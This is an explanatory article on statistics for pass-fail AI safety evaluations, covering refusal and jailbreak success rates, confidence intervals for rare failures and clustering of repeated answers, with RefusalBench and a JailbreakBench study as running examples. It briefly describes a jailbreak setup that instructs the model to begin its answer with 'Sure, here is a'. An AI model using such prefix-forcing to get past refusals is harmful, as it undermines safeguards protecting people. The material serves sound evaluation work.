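# Statistical methods for analysing pass-fail results of AI safety evaluations

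## Pass-fail data and the rate they are meant to estimate

A safety evaluation gives an AI model a set of prompts or tasks and checks its responses. Many evaluations record one of two outcomes for each response, such as whether the model refused a request or whether a jailbreak (a prompt written to get a model past its restrictions) worked. Language models sample their answers partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt on the first try and fully comply on the second. The set of prompts also depends on chance and on the test writer's choices. A figure such as "the model refuses 62% of harmful requests" is therefore based on a limited number of answers to a limited number of prompts. Statistical methods help estimate how much that figure would have changed with another run or a different set of prompts.

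The raw data fit in a table with one row per answer. The values here are invented.

| Model | Item | Trial | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An item is one test prompt or task. A trial is one answer sampled from a model on one item, and a judge (a person, a rule or another language model) scores it 0 or 1. A cluster is a group of observations that tend to agree, such as model A's two answers to item 2.

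The refusal rate is the share of trials in which the model declines. Model A declined in three of four trials, so its rate is 75%, but this figure means little unless the analyst states which prompts were used and what counted as declining. For the attack success rate, the analyst also needs to state whether it is the share of jailbreak trials that yield the forbidden output or the share of items that yield it at least once within a stated number of trials. If an attack on a single item works once in five attempts, the first definition gives 20% and the second gives 100%.

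### The running example

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 19 language models decline biological research prompts. It is a preprint, and all five authors work at one company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, but the data and code are public and the design suits the purpose here.

The benchmark has 141 prompts in 47 matched triples. The prompts in each triple share a task and differ only in risk tier: benign, borderline or dual-use (legitimate research that could also be used for harm). In May 2026, each of the 19 models answered every prompt five times at temperature 0.7 (temperature controls how random the answers are), for a planned total of 19 × 141 × 5 = 13,395 trials. Six requests timed out, leaving 13,389 scored trials, or about 705 per model.

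A separate control set holds 15 prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time. The same 19 models also responded to each of these five times, giving another 1,425 rows, which the main analysis excludes. The control prompts help interpret a low refusal rate by distinguishing a model that rarely refuses the main prompts but always refuses the control prompts from one that answers both.

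The rows in these data are clustered at several levels. A model's five answers to the same prompt tend to agree. The three prompts in each triple share a task, and the triples fall into eight task areas, so some agreement is also likely within triples and within areas.

The 0 or 1 in each main row simplifies five labels that three judge models voted on: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-response. The paper gives three rules for which labels count as a refusal. The methods section counts direct refusals and non-responses, the results section counts direct and indirect refusals, and a supplement describes the main analysis as counting all three. The choice of rule makes little difference to the refusal rate on the whole dataset (30.2% under the results section's rule, 31.5% with all three labels), but it could make a large difference for a model that often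 refuses indirectly.

### From a rate to an estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity that an analyst wants to estimate. The observed rate is an estimate of it, and two observed rates are worth comparing only if their estimands are worth comparing.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If the first figure is survival after two years and the second is survival after three, the comparison is invalid however many patients take part. They argue that comparisons of attack success rates often have the same flaw. They define the estimand for a jailbreak test using three parts: an ideal criterion for success, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attack takes place. The judge approximates the ideal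 criterion and the list of prompts approximates the distribution of requests, and either approximation can be poor.

A model's refusal rate can depend heavily on the system prompt (the standing instruction that comes before the user's request). In a side test on 36 prompts, Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts. The refusal rates of the three models from companies other than Anthropic moved by 27 to 87 percentage points, mostly under an instruction to refuse when in doubt, while those of the two Anthropic models moved by at most 7. So "the refusal rate of model X" does not fully describe an estimand without the test conditions, and for some models this omission matters a lot.

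### The same items or new ones

Even with the judge and the conditions settled, one ambiguity remains. Write pᵢ for the probability that a model refuses item i, which is the share of refusals it would reach over endless trials on that item. With m items in the test, the fixed-benchmark rate is the plain average

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / m.

The generalised rate is the expected value of p over the wider population of items from which the m items supposedly come. This form of the distinction comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026). The report defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance conditional on a fixed benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" as performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark.

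The observed average estimates both. What differs is the uncertainty around it, and describing that takes three standard terms.

The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate over hypothetical repetitions of the study. A confidence interval is a range computed by a method meant to capture the true value in a stated share of those repetitions, usually 95%. The actual share is the method's coverage. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 100 unrelated items with one answer each, 50 of them refusals, the standard error is 5 percentage points and the interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

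A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if some null hypothesis (typically "no difference") were true. If a model refuses 9 of 10 unrelated items and the null hypothesis is a refusal rate of 50%, the results at least that extreme are 0, 1, 9 or 10 refusals. Their combined probability under the null hypothesis is 22 in 1,024, so p = 0.021. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

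All three terms depend on imagining the study repeated, and the two estimands differ in what changes in the repeat. Only the answers change for the fixed-benchmark rate, while both the items and the answers change for the generalised rate. The table shows three invented models, each tested on four items with five answers per item. For the last column, we assume that new items come from a population with the same mix of rates as the four shown.

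| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average | Standard error, same items | Standard error, new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 points | 25 points |
| B | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% | 50% | 9 points | 18 points |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 11 points | 11 points |

Model A always refuses two of the four items and never refuses the others. Anyone who reruns the test gets exactly 50% again, so the fixed-benchmark rate has no uncertainty. The generalised rate is very uncertain, because four new items could easily include three or four that Model A always refuses. Model A therefore has the most certain fixed-benchmark rate of the models but the least certain generalised rate. Each of Model C's answers is a coin toss, so its fixed-benchmark rate is uncertain, but replacing the items adds no further uncertainty because they are all alike.

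Model A is a small version of an extreme case in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026), where half the problems have a success probability of 0 and half have a success probability of 1. Real benchmarks can be fairly close to this case. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. This is a capability test, but the data have the same pass-fail form. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Treating every run as an independent observation gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

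Which rate to report depends on the claim. According to Ye, the fixed-benchmark rate suits results on a published benchmark, comparisons of two models on the same problems, and audits of a fixed bank of items. The generalised rate is the target when the items stand in for a wider class of tasks. The choice can change the conclusion. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of AI 800-3, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The summary offers no single formula for all cases and leaves the choice to evaluators, provided they state it.

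### Is there a population of prompts?

The generalised rate requires a population of items, and for many safety tests it is hard to say what that population is. For example, a set of 100 hand-written jailbreak prompts comes from a few people who wrote them, perhaps borrowing some from online forums, and kept the ones that looked promising rather than drawing them at random from a population.

Analysts commonly get around this problem by assuming that the questions were sampled from a larger population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population and derives the usual standard error formulas from that assumption. Statisticians in other fields have objected to this step. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, wrote about research on crime and punishment, where the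 data are often whatever records were available. They argue that an imaginary population is "defined in an essentially circular way", as the population from which the sample would count as a random draw. They say an analyst who wants to use one must explain how the process that produced the data could amount to random sampling, and they doubt that anyone can do so for most convenience samples.

In one simulation of probation officers issuing citations, the chance of a citation is 50% after a citation and 10% otherwise. With 17 citations in 100 cases, the usual formula, which assumes independent decisions, gives a standard error of 3.8 percentage points. The true standard error is 5.8, about 50% larger. Jailbreak results plausibly have a similar dependence, because someone who finds a trick that works will write five variants of it, producing a run of successes.

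Selection is another, arguably worse, problem. If the writers kept the prompts that had succeeded against an earlier model, the set over-represents successful attacks. A standard error measures variability from sample to sample, so it does not capture this bias, however many prompts there are.

Berk and Freedman's simplest alternative is to treat the data as the whole population and not generalise beyond it. This works better for language models than for crime records because a model's answers really are more or less random draws, since the software picks each word with a random number generator. The prompts are not random draws, but an interval for the fixed-benchmark rate requires no assumption about where they came from. It relies only on the randomness in the answers and the absence of complications such as a provider that returns stored answers to repeated requests.

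One argument for generalising anyway is that people want to know how a model will handle the next jailbreak prompt. Hardly anyone cares about 100 particular prompts for their own sake, least of all once the developer has seen them. Sills (2022), in *Process, Population, and Sample*, defends this kind of inference in general terms, arguing that researchers often want to learn about a process and its associated population, and that the individuals generated so far are a means to that end. For jailbreaks, the process might be the same writers working to the same brief for another month, which gives a narrow but not empty population. A second, practical argument is that if an analyst reports only the fixed-benchmark interval, many readers will apply it to new prompts regardless, and it will usually be too narrow for that use.

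Some benchmarks provide a better basis for generalising than a collection of hand-written prompts. For its control set, RefusalBench first listed 43 eligible database records and then picked 15 by a fixed rotation through the task areas. Generalising from the 15 to the 43 therefore involves a fully listed population, but no such list supports generalising further, to everything a model ought to refuse.

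A generalisation can also be justified without random sampling. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) gives the usual condition as independent sampling from one distribution, or at least a representative sample of a population, and adds that the choice of items also needs a theoretical justification. Even without random sampling, a test has a better claim to generalise if its developers can show that its prompts cover the known kinds of attack.

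*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that statistical testing was rare. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that cites the review, only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling.

Zhou and colleagues used the newest problems on a programming website, so they call the population reading "an idealisation" and report the fixed-benchmark reading next to it. This approach would also be sensible for jailbreak prompts. The generalised interval is then best read as a rough minimum for the uncertainty about new prompts of the same kind, since groups of similar prompts would widen it further. It does not measure the uncertainty about other kinds of attack.

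### Odds and log-odds

A rate must stay between 0% and 100%, so a change that adds 10 percentage points to a refusal rate of 50% cannot add 10 points to a rate of 95%. The methods described later therefore use log-odds. The odds of an outcome with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 (1 to 99) | −4.60 |
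| 10% | 0.111 (1 to 9) | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 (1 to 1) | 0 |
| 90% | 9 (9 to 1) | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 (99 to 1) | 4.60 |

The log-odds scale is symmetric around 50% and stretches out towards both ends. Going from 50% to 90% adds 2.20 to the log-odds, and going from 90% to 99% adds 2.40. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, which is a problem in safety data, where models that always or never refuse are common.

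An odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another. An odds ratio of 9 could mean that the refusal rate rises from 10% to 50%, from 50% to 90%, or from 90% to 98.8%. It means roughly "nine times as often" only when both rates are small.

### Three things called averaging

An evaluator who reports an "average refusal rate" may have done any of three calculations.

Averaging over trials within an item turns the five answers of one model to one prompt into an item rate: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Here one observation is a trial. (For some analyses Weidener and colleagues instead keep the most common of the five labels. That is a vote, and it makes three refusals in five look the same as five in five.)

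For each model in RefusalBench, averaging over items means taking the mean of its 141 item rates, with each item counting as one observation.

Pooling divides all refusals by all rows, ignoring which item each row came from. It counts each row as one observation, so the same model appears to have 705 observations, as if each answer had come from a different prompt.

When every item has the same number of trials, the average over items and the pooled rate are equal. They can differ when some answers are missing. For example, if one item has five refusals in five trials and another has none in four, the average over items is 50% and the pooled rate is 5/9, or 56%. In RefusalBench, only six of 13,395 rows are missing, so the difference is negligible, but it still matters whether the data are counted as 141 observations or 705.

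## Confidence intervals for a single pass or failure rate

The simplest test has n independent items and one answer to each. If x of the answers are failures, the observed failure rate is p̂ = x/n. When the items are drawn at random from a population, each answer has the same probability p of being a failure, which is the generalised rate, and x follows a binomial distribution. The same formulas apply to refusals or any other yes-or-no outcome, and to n separate answers to a single prompt. Binomial intervals are, if anything, too wide for the fixed-benchmark rate, and the excess width can't be estimated from one answer per item.

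### The textbook interval

An answer that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). Variances of independent answers add, so the average of n answers has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root of that. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent observations has a roughly normal distribution, and a normal variable lands within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. Nobody knows p, so the analyst puts p̂ in its place:

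p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

If a model refuses 43 of RefusalBench's 141 prompts, with one response per prompt, its refusal rate is 30.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.9% to 38.1%.

The formula is unreliable when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. If the model refuses none of the 141 prompts, then p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the true refusal rate is known exactly. If it refuses two, the interval runs from −0.5% to 3.4%, even though a refusal rate can't be negative. In any test of 14 or more items, the lower limit is negative whenever the count is one, two or three.

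In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) plotted textbook intervals for models on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15. Some intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%. Safety tests are especially prone to these faults because developers train models to refuse nearly all clearly harmful requests, so the failure rates of interest are often close to zero.

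### Three replacements

Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids putting p̂ in place of p inside the standard error. It contains every value of p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96.

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, and its two roots are the limits:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The centre of this interval is the rate the analyst would get after adding about 1.92 imaginary failures and 1.92 imaginary passes to the data. Adding them pulls the centre towards 50% and prevents the interval from having zero width or extending outside the range from 0 to 1. For 2 refusals in 141, the interval runs from 0.4% to 5.0%. Its coverage is usually close to 95%, but this is not guaranteed for any particular p because Wilson's method still uses the normal approximation.

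The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which x or more failures would have that probability. Software finds both from quantiles of the Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

lower limit = 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)
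upper limit = 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval has a lower limit of 0 when x = 0 and an upper limit of 1 when x = n. For 2 in 141, it runs from 0.2% to 5.0%. Its coverage is at least 95% for every p and n, as long as the answers are independent and share the same p. However, it is often wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues generally prefer Wilson's interval.

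The third method is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for p chosen before seeing the data. A Beta(a, b) prior has a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and Beta(1, 1) is flat, so all rates are equally likely. The probability of the data is proportional to p^x × (1 − p)^(n−x). Multiplying the two gives the updated distribution, or posterior:

Beta(a + x, b + n − x)

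So a and b act like counts of earlier failures and passes. A 95% credible interval runs from the 2.5% quantile of the posterior to the 97.5% quantile. For 2 failures in 141 under the flat prior, that is 0.4% to 5.0%. If the prior is right, p has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. The 95% of an ordinary confidence interval describes the method and not the single interval, though people often read it as the probability that p lies inside.

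### No failures in 100

Suppose a red team (people hired to attack a model) tries 100 independent jailbreak prompts, once each, and none works. The four methods give these 95% intervals for the attack success rate.

| Method | Upper limit with no failures | Interval for 0 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0 | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | z² / (n + z²) | 0% to 3.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1 − 0.025^(1/n) | 0% to 3.6% |
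| Beta posterior, flat prior | 1 − 0.025^(1/(n+1)) | 0.03% to 3.6% |

The three replacements give nearly the same interval. Clopper-Pearson is slightly narrower than Wilson here, so the usual criticism that it is too wide doesn't apply when no failures are observed.

These intervals reserve 2.5% of error for each side. With no failures the lower limit is zero or next to it, and an evaluator who only wants to claim that the rate is below some limit can put the full 5% on the upper side. The limit is then the p that solves

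(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

If none of n independent trials fails, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for the failure rate p is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For n = 100, the limit is 2.95%. The solution is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence of a low failure rate. RefusalBench's control set, for example, has 15 prompts and a target refusal rate of 95%. If a model refuses all 15 on the first try, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 18%. This result is far from showing that the model would refuse 95% of similar prompts.

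The next table gives the number of clean trials needed to bring the upper limit below a target.

| Claimed failure rate | One-sided exact limit | Two-sided Clopper-Pearson | Two-sided Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 72 | 73 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 368 | 381 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 | 3,838 |

Claiming a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials, all without a failure. With one failure, a one-sided claim of "below 1%" requires 473 trials instead of 299.

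An evaluator can't plan the smaller number of trials and then switch to the larger one after a failure, because the usual confidence intervals assume that the evaluator fixed the number of trials in advance. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 1%, so the claim that it is below 1% is false. A plan of 299 trials would pass the model by luck 5% of the time. If the evaluator responds to a single failure by extending the test to 473 trials, and passes the model if there are no more failures, the chance of wrongly passing it rises to 7.6%. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Bayesian posterior stays valid when earlier results decide what to sample next. But the posterior still depends on the prior, and for rare failures that dependence can be large.

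### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods on simulated tests where they knew the true rate. They drew 100 true rates at random, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They repeated this five times with new random seeds.

With 100 items, the textbook 95% interval captured the true rate only 92.5% of the time, roughly what an analyst would get by using 1.78 standard errors instead of 1.96. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal coverage even in small samples, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either.

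The bootstrap did badly too. It draws many new samples from the observed answers, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages as the uncertainty. If all the observed answers are passes, all the resampled ones are too, so the interval again has zero width. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also simulated small evaluations and warns against bootstrap intervals when there are fewer than 100 items. His software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15.

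The Bayesian interval did well partly because its flat prior is the same distribution from which the simulation drew the true rates. When the two match, a 95% credible interval covers the truth 95% of the time on average at any sample size. Bowyer and colleagues tested the effect of a mismatch by drawing true rates from distributions centred near 17%, 50% and 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, though the problem faded fairly quickly as the samples grew. Wilson's interval uses no prior, so its result doesn't depend on such a match.

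For safety work, a bigger problem is that the 92.5% figure averages over all true rates, and only about 4% of the simulated rates were below 2% or above 98%. Coverage calculated exactly from the binomial distribution varies widely from one true rate to another.

| True failure rate | Items | Expected failures | Textbook | Wilson, or Beta with flat prior | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
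| 50% | 100 | 50 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 63% | 92% | 98% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 92% | 98% |

A test expected to produce one failure will produce none about 37% of the time. The textbook (Wald) interval then runs from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true failure rate. Going from 100 items to 1,000 doesn't help if the failure rate is ten times lower, because the expected number of failures is still one.

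The textbook interval also tends to make a model look safer than it is, because it falls below the true failure rate more often than above it. With a true failure rate of 10% and 100 items, the interval lies entirely below the true rate in 5.8% of tests and entirely above it in 1.0%, when both figures should be 2.5%.

When failures are rare, Wilson's interval tends to err in the opposite direction, by lying too high. At a true failure rate of 0.17%, a test of 100 items has a 16% chance of producing at least one failure. Even a single failure gives an interval that starts at 0.18%, just above the true rate, so coverage is only 84%. For an evaluator who wants an upper limit on the failure rate, this error is less serious than that of the textbook interval. Clopper-Pearson is the better choice for someone who needs a guarantee in both directions.

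### When the central limit theorem is good enough

Miller, by contrast, recommends standard errors from the central limit theorem for any evaluation with finite variance and "a large number of questions", and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. He also suggests printing the standard error in parentheses under each score. For a model with no failures in 100, the reported failure rate would be 0.0% with a standard error of 0.0%.

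The two positions are closer than the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper suggests. They accept that the central limit theorem works on benchmarks with thousands of examples, and they don't name a sample size above which it is safe, because that depends on the context. Their argument is mostly practical, since the alternatives are about as easy to compute (the free Python library SciPy includes both Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals), do no worse in large samples and do much better in small ones.

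A few cases show where the choice makes a difference.

| Observed failures | Textbook | Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| 43 in 141 | 22.9% to 38.1% | 23.5% to 38.5% |
| 10 in 100 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 2 in 3,000 | −0.03% to 0.16% | 0.02% to 0.24% |

The difference between the two intervals in the first row would rarely change a decision. In the last row, the textbook upper limit is a third lower than Wilson's, even though the test has 3,000 items. The choice of method should therefore depend on how many times the rarer outcome occurs rather than on the number of questions. Either method will do with a few dozen failures and a few dozen passes, but the textbook interval is a poor choice with fewer than about ten of either, however long the test is.

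Unlike the standard Wilson formula, Miller's formula also handles fractional scores and, with an adjustment, groups of related questions.

### What a prior does to a rare failure

The choice among ordinary priors barely affects the result when 50 of 100 items fail, but it can determine the result when none fail. All four rows below are based on 0 failures in 100 items.

| Prior | Posterior | Posterior mean | Upper limit, two-sided 95% |
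|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), flat | Beta(1, 101) | 0.98% | 3.6% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(0.5, 100.5) | 0.50% | 2.5% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | Beta(0.1, 100.1) | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| Beta(1, 101), as after 100 earlier clean trials | Beta(1, 201) | 0.50% | 1.8% |

The second and third priors put most of their weight on failure rates near 0% and 100%, and after 100 passes only the rates near 0% remain plausible. The last prior is reasonable if the 100 earlier trials used comparable prompts on the same model. If they came from an older version, the narrower interval depends on the untested assumption that the two versions have similar failure rates.

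Kher and colleagues applied this kind of model to refusals in an extended version of a November 2025 workshop paper by Longjohn and colleagues. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of requests that models should refuse. Each request included an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here is a", and they collected at least 100 answers to each prompt at temperature 1. They gave each prompt its own refusal probability and chose a separate Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior for each probability because they expected a language model to refuse a given prompt nearly always or nearly never.

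They then asked how many of the 100 prompts had a refusal probability above 95%. Based on the observed rates over all the stored answers, 95 did. A single run at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next word, looked more favourable than the posterior. The posterior also gave a 90% probability that the model refused at least one prompt less than 2% of the time. An average over prompts would have hidden that prompt, and a single run could have shown that it got through once but not that it nearly always does.

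Kher and colleagues simulated prompts that all had a true refusal probability of almost exactly 1, and found that the model needed many answers before its posterior put a high probability on all the prompts being above 95%. A single prompt shows why. With the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, ten refusals in ten answers give only a 69% probability that the true rate exceeds 95%, while 50 in 50 give 98%.

The caution depends heavily on the prior. Kher and colleagues repeated the analysis under five priors, from the flat Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.1, 0.1). With five answers for each of 100 prompts, the average error in the estimated number of prompts with a refusal rate above 95% was about 60 prompts larger under the worst prior than under the best. If a prompt gets five refusals in five answers, the probability that its refusal rate exceeds 95% is 26% under the flat prior, 54% under Beta(0.5, 0.5) and 89% under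 Beta(0.1, 0.1). Among 95 such prompts, the expected number with a rate above 95% is therefore 25 under the flat prior and 85 under Beta(0.1, 0.1).

Part of the problem is that the analysis applies the prior separately to each prompt. If a model refuses all 100 prompts five times each, the flat prior puts the mean refusal rate at 6/7 for each prompt, so the estimated average is 86% even though none of the 500 answers was a failure. Treating the 500 answers as one sample with a single flat prior would give 99.8%, but this assumes that all the prompts have the same refusal probability. Kher and colleagues suggest future work on a hierarchical model, which would use data from all the prompts to estimate how much they vary. When there is too little data to outweigh the prior, an evaluator who reports a Bayesian limit on a rare failure should state the prior and show the limit under at least one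 other.

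## Repeated answers and related prompts

The binomial intervals above assume one answer to each of n unrelated items, but few safety tests meet that assumption. RefusalBench has five answers to every prompt, and a jailbreak set may contain dozens of requests that follow the same few templates. Repeated answers and answers to similar prompts add information, but usually less than the same number of answers to unrelated prompts would.

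### Variance between and within items

Suppose a test has n items drawn at random from a population, and a model answers each one K times. The model's refusal probability p differs from item to item. The between-item variance is the variance of p over the population. The within-item variance is the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance of one answer to a given item. As Miller shows, the two parts add:

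variance of the observed rate = (between + within/K) / n

Model B in the first section's table of invented models refused its four items 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% of the time. Its between-item variance is 0.10 and its within-item variance is 0.15. With five answers per item, the variance of its average refusal rate is (0.10 + 0.15/5)/4 = 0.0325. The square root is 0.18, the 18 points in the table's "new items" column. The fixed-benchmark rate uses the same items each time, so its variance includes only the within-item part, 0.15/5/4 = 0.0075. The square root is about 0.09, or 9 points.

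Miller works through a case where every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally common. The between-item variance is then 1/12. The average of p is 1/2 and the average of p² is 1/3, so the within-item variance is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The standard errors below are for a test of 100 items.

| Answers per item | between + within/K | Variance compared with one answer | Standard error, new items | Standard error, same items |
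|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 100% | 5.0 points | 4.1 points |
| 2 | 1/6 | 67% | 4.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 1/8 | 50% | 3.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 6 | 1/9 | 44% | 3.3 points | 1.7 points |
| No limit | 1/12 | 33% | 2.9 points | 0 points |

The standard error of the fixed-benchmark rate shrinks towards zero as K grows, so repeated answers are enough to estimate that rate precisely. For the generalised rate, repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance in this example, and only more items will reduce the rest. With 600 answers in total, six answers to each of 100 items give a standard error of 3.3 points, while one answer to each of 600 items gives 2.0 points. In general, if the total number of answers is fixed and new items cost no more than new answers, one answer per item gives the smallest standard error for the generalised rate.

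New items often take more work than repeated answers, since somebody has to write and check them. Miller advises raising K, the number of answers per item, until the within-item variance divided by K is small compared with the between-item variance. Further answers barely help after that. Repeating prompts also helps safety evaluators find the ones that get past a model's safeguards only some of the time.

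To get the standard error for the generalised rate, the analyst averages the K answers to each item, takes the standard deviation of the n item rates and divides by √n. The spread of the item rates already includes both parts of the variance, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate them separately. For the fixed-benchmark rate, the analyst computes p̂(1 − p̂)/(K − 1) for each item, adds these up, takes the square root and divides by n. This requires at least two answers per item, and it gives zero if every item's answers are unanimous, a fault it shares with the textbook interval.

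If the answer is a single word, as in a multiple-choice test, and the evaluator can read the probability the model assigns to that word, the probability can serve as the item's score. No sampling is needed, and the within-item variance is zero. This is rarely possible when refusals are written in free text.

### Why a lower temperature doesn't help

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove within-item variance, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. This setting reduces the variance because the model then gives much the same answer every time.

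His example is a true-or-false test with one-word answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 turns an item that the model passes more than half the time into a certain pass, and one that it passes less than half the time into a certain failure. If the items' pass rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, half of them become 0 and half become 1. This removes the within-item variance but raises the between-item variance from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated answers can't reduce the between-item variance. The total variance is 1/4, the same as for a single answer at temperature 1, because a 0-or-1 outcome with average μ has variance μ(1 − μ) however that variance splits into parts.

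The total variance can fall if the average changes, but then the test is estimating a different quantity. In a second example, the item rates are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. The average rises from 2/3 at temperature 1 to 3/4 at temperature 0, a shift of about 8 percentage points, and the between-item variance rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. In a safety test, such a shift could hide failures. Under the same simple rule, a model that refuses each harmful prompt 90% of the time would appear never to fail at temperature 0.

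### 75 refusals from 15 prompts

Counting repeated trials as separate items can make a confidence interval too narrow, as in RefusalBench's control set. Seven of the 19 models refused in all 75 control trials, and Weidener and colleagues give each of them a Wilson interval of 95.1% to 100%, with a lower limit just above the control set's 95% target. But the 75 answers come from only 15 prompts, which in turn come from only eight templates. If each prompt is counted once, 15 refusals out of 15 give a Wilson lower limit of 79.6%.

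| What counts as one observation | Result | Wilson lower limit | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer | 75 of 75 | 95.1% | The model's average refusal rate on these 15 prompts is at least 95% |
| A prompt | 15 of 15 | 79.6% | The model would refuse at least 80% of the time on new prompts of this kind |
| A template | 8 of 8 | 67.6% | The model would refuse at least 68% of the time on prompts from new templates of this kind |

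The first claim is sound, even if the 15 prompts have different refusal rates. For a given average rate, 75 refusals in a row are most likely when all the prompts have the same rate, so any differences between them make the limit more conservative. However, the limit applies to the average rate, and each prompt has only five refusals in five answers, which gives a Wilson lower limit of 57%.

The second claim is the one most readers care about. The last two rows also assume that the prompts or templates are roughly a random sample. Counting each prompt once is a worst case, in which four further answers to the same prompt add no information. They may well add some, but these data can't show how much, because with no failures there is no variance to split into parts. A lower limit of 95% for new prompts would require 73 trials without a failure, as calculated earlier, each on a different prompt.

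### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

When the results do vary, the analyst can measure how far answers to the same item agree. The intraclass correlation, usually written ρ, is the share of the variance that lies between clusters:

ρ = between / (between + within)

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. If a model always gives the same answer to a given prompt, ρ is 1. If every prompt has the same refusal probability, ρ is 0. In Miller's uniform example, ρ is (1/12)/(1/4), or 1/3.

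The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. For clusters of m observations each, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

This is another form of the variance formula from the start of the section, with m in place of K. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective number, which is the number of independent observations that would have been equally informative.

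If an evaluation collects 50 answers to each of 20 prompts and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 1,000 answers give as much information as about 39 independent ones. Suppose the generalised refusal rate is exactly 50% and an analyst tests at the 5% level whether it differs from 50%. Treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points, so the analyst will find a difference whenever the observed rate is more than 3.1 points from 50%. The real standard error is √25.5, or about 5, times as large, at 8.0 points, so the test will give a false alarm in about 70% of studies instead of the intended 5%.

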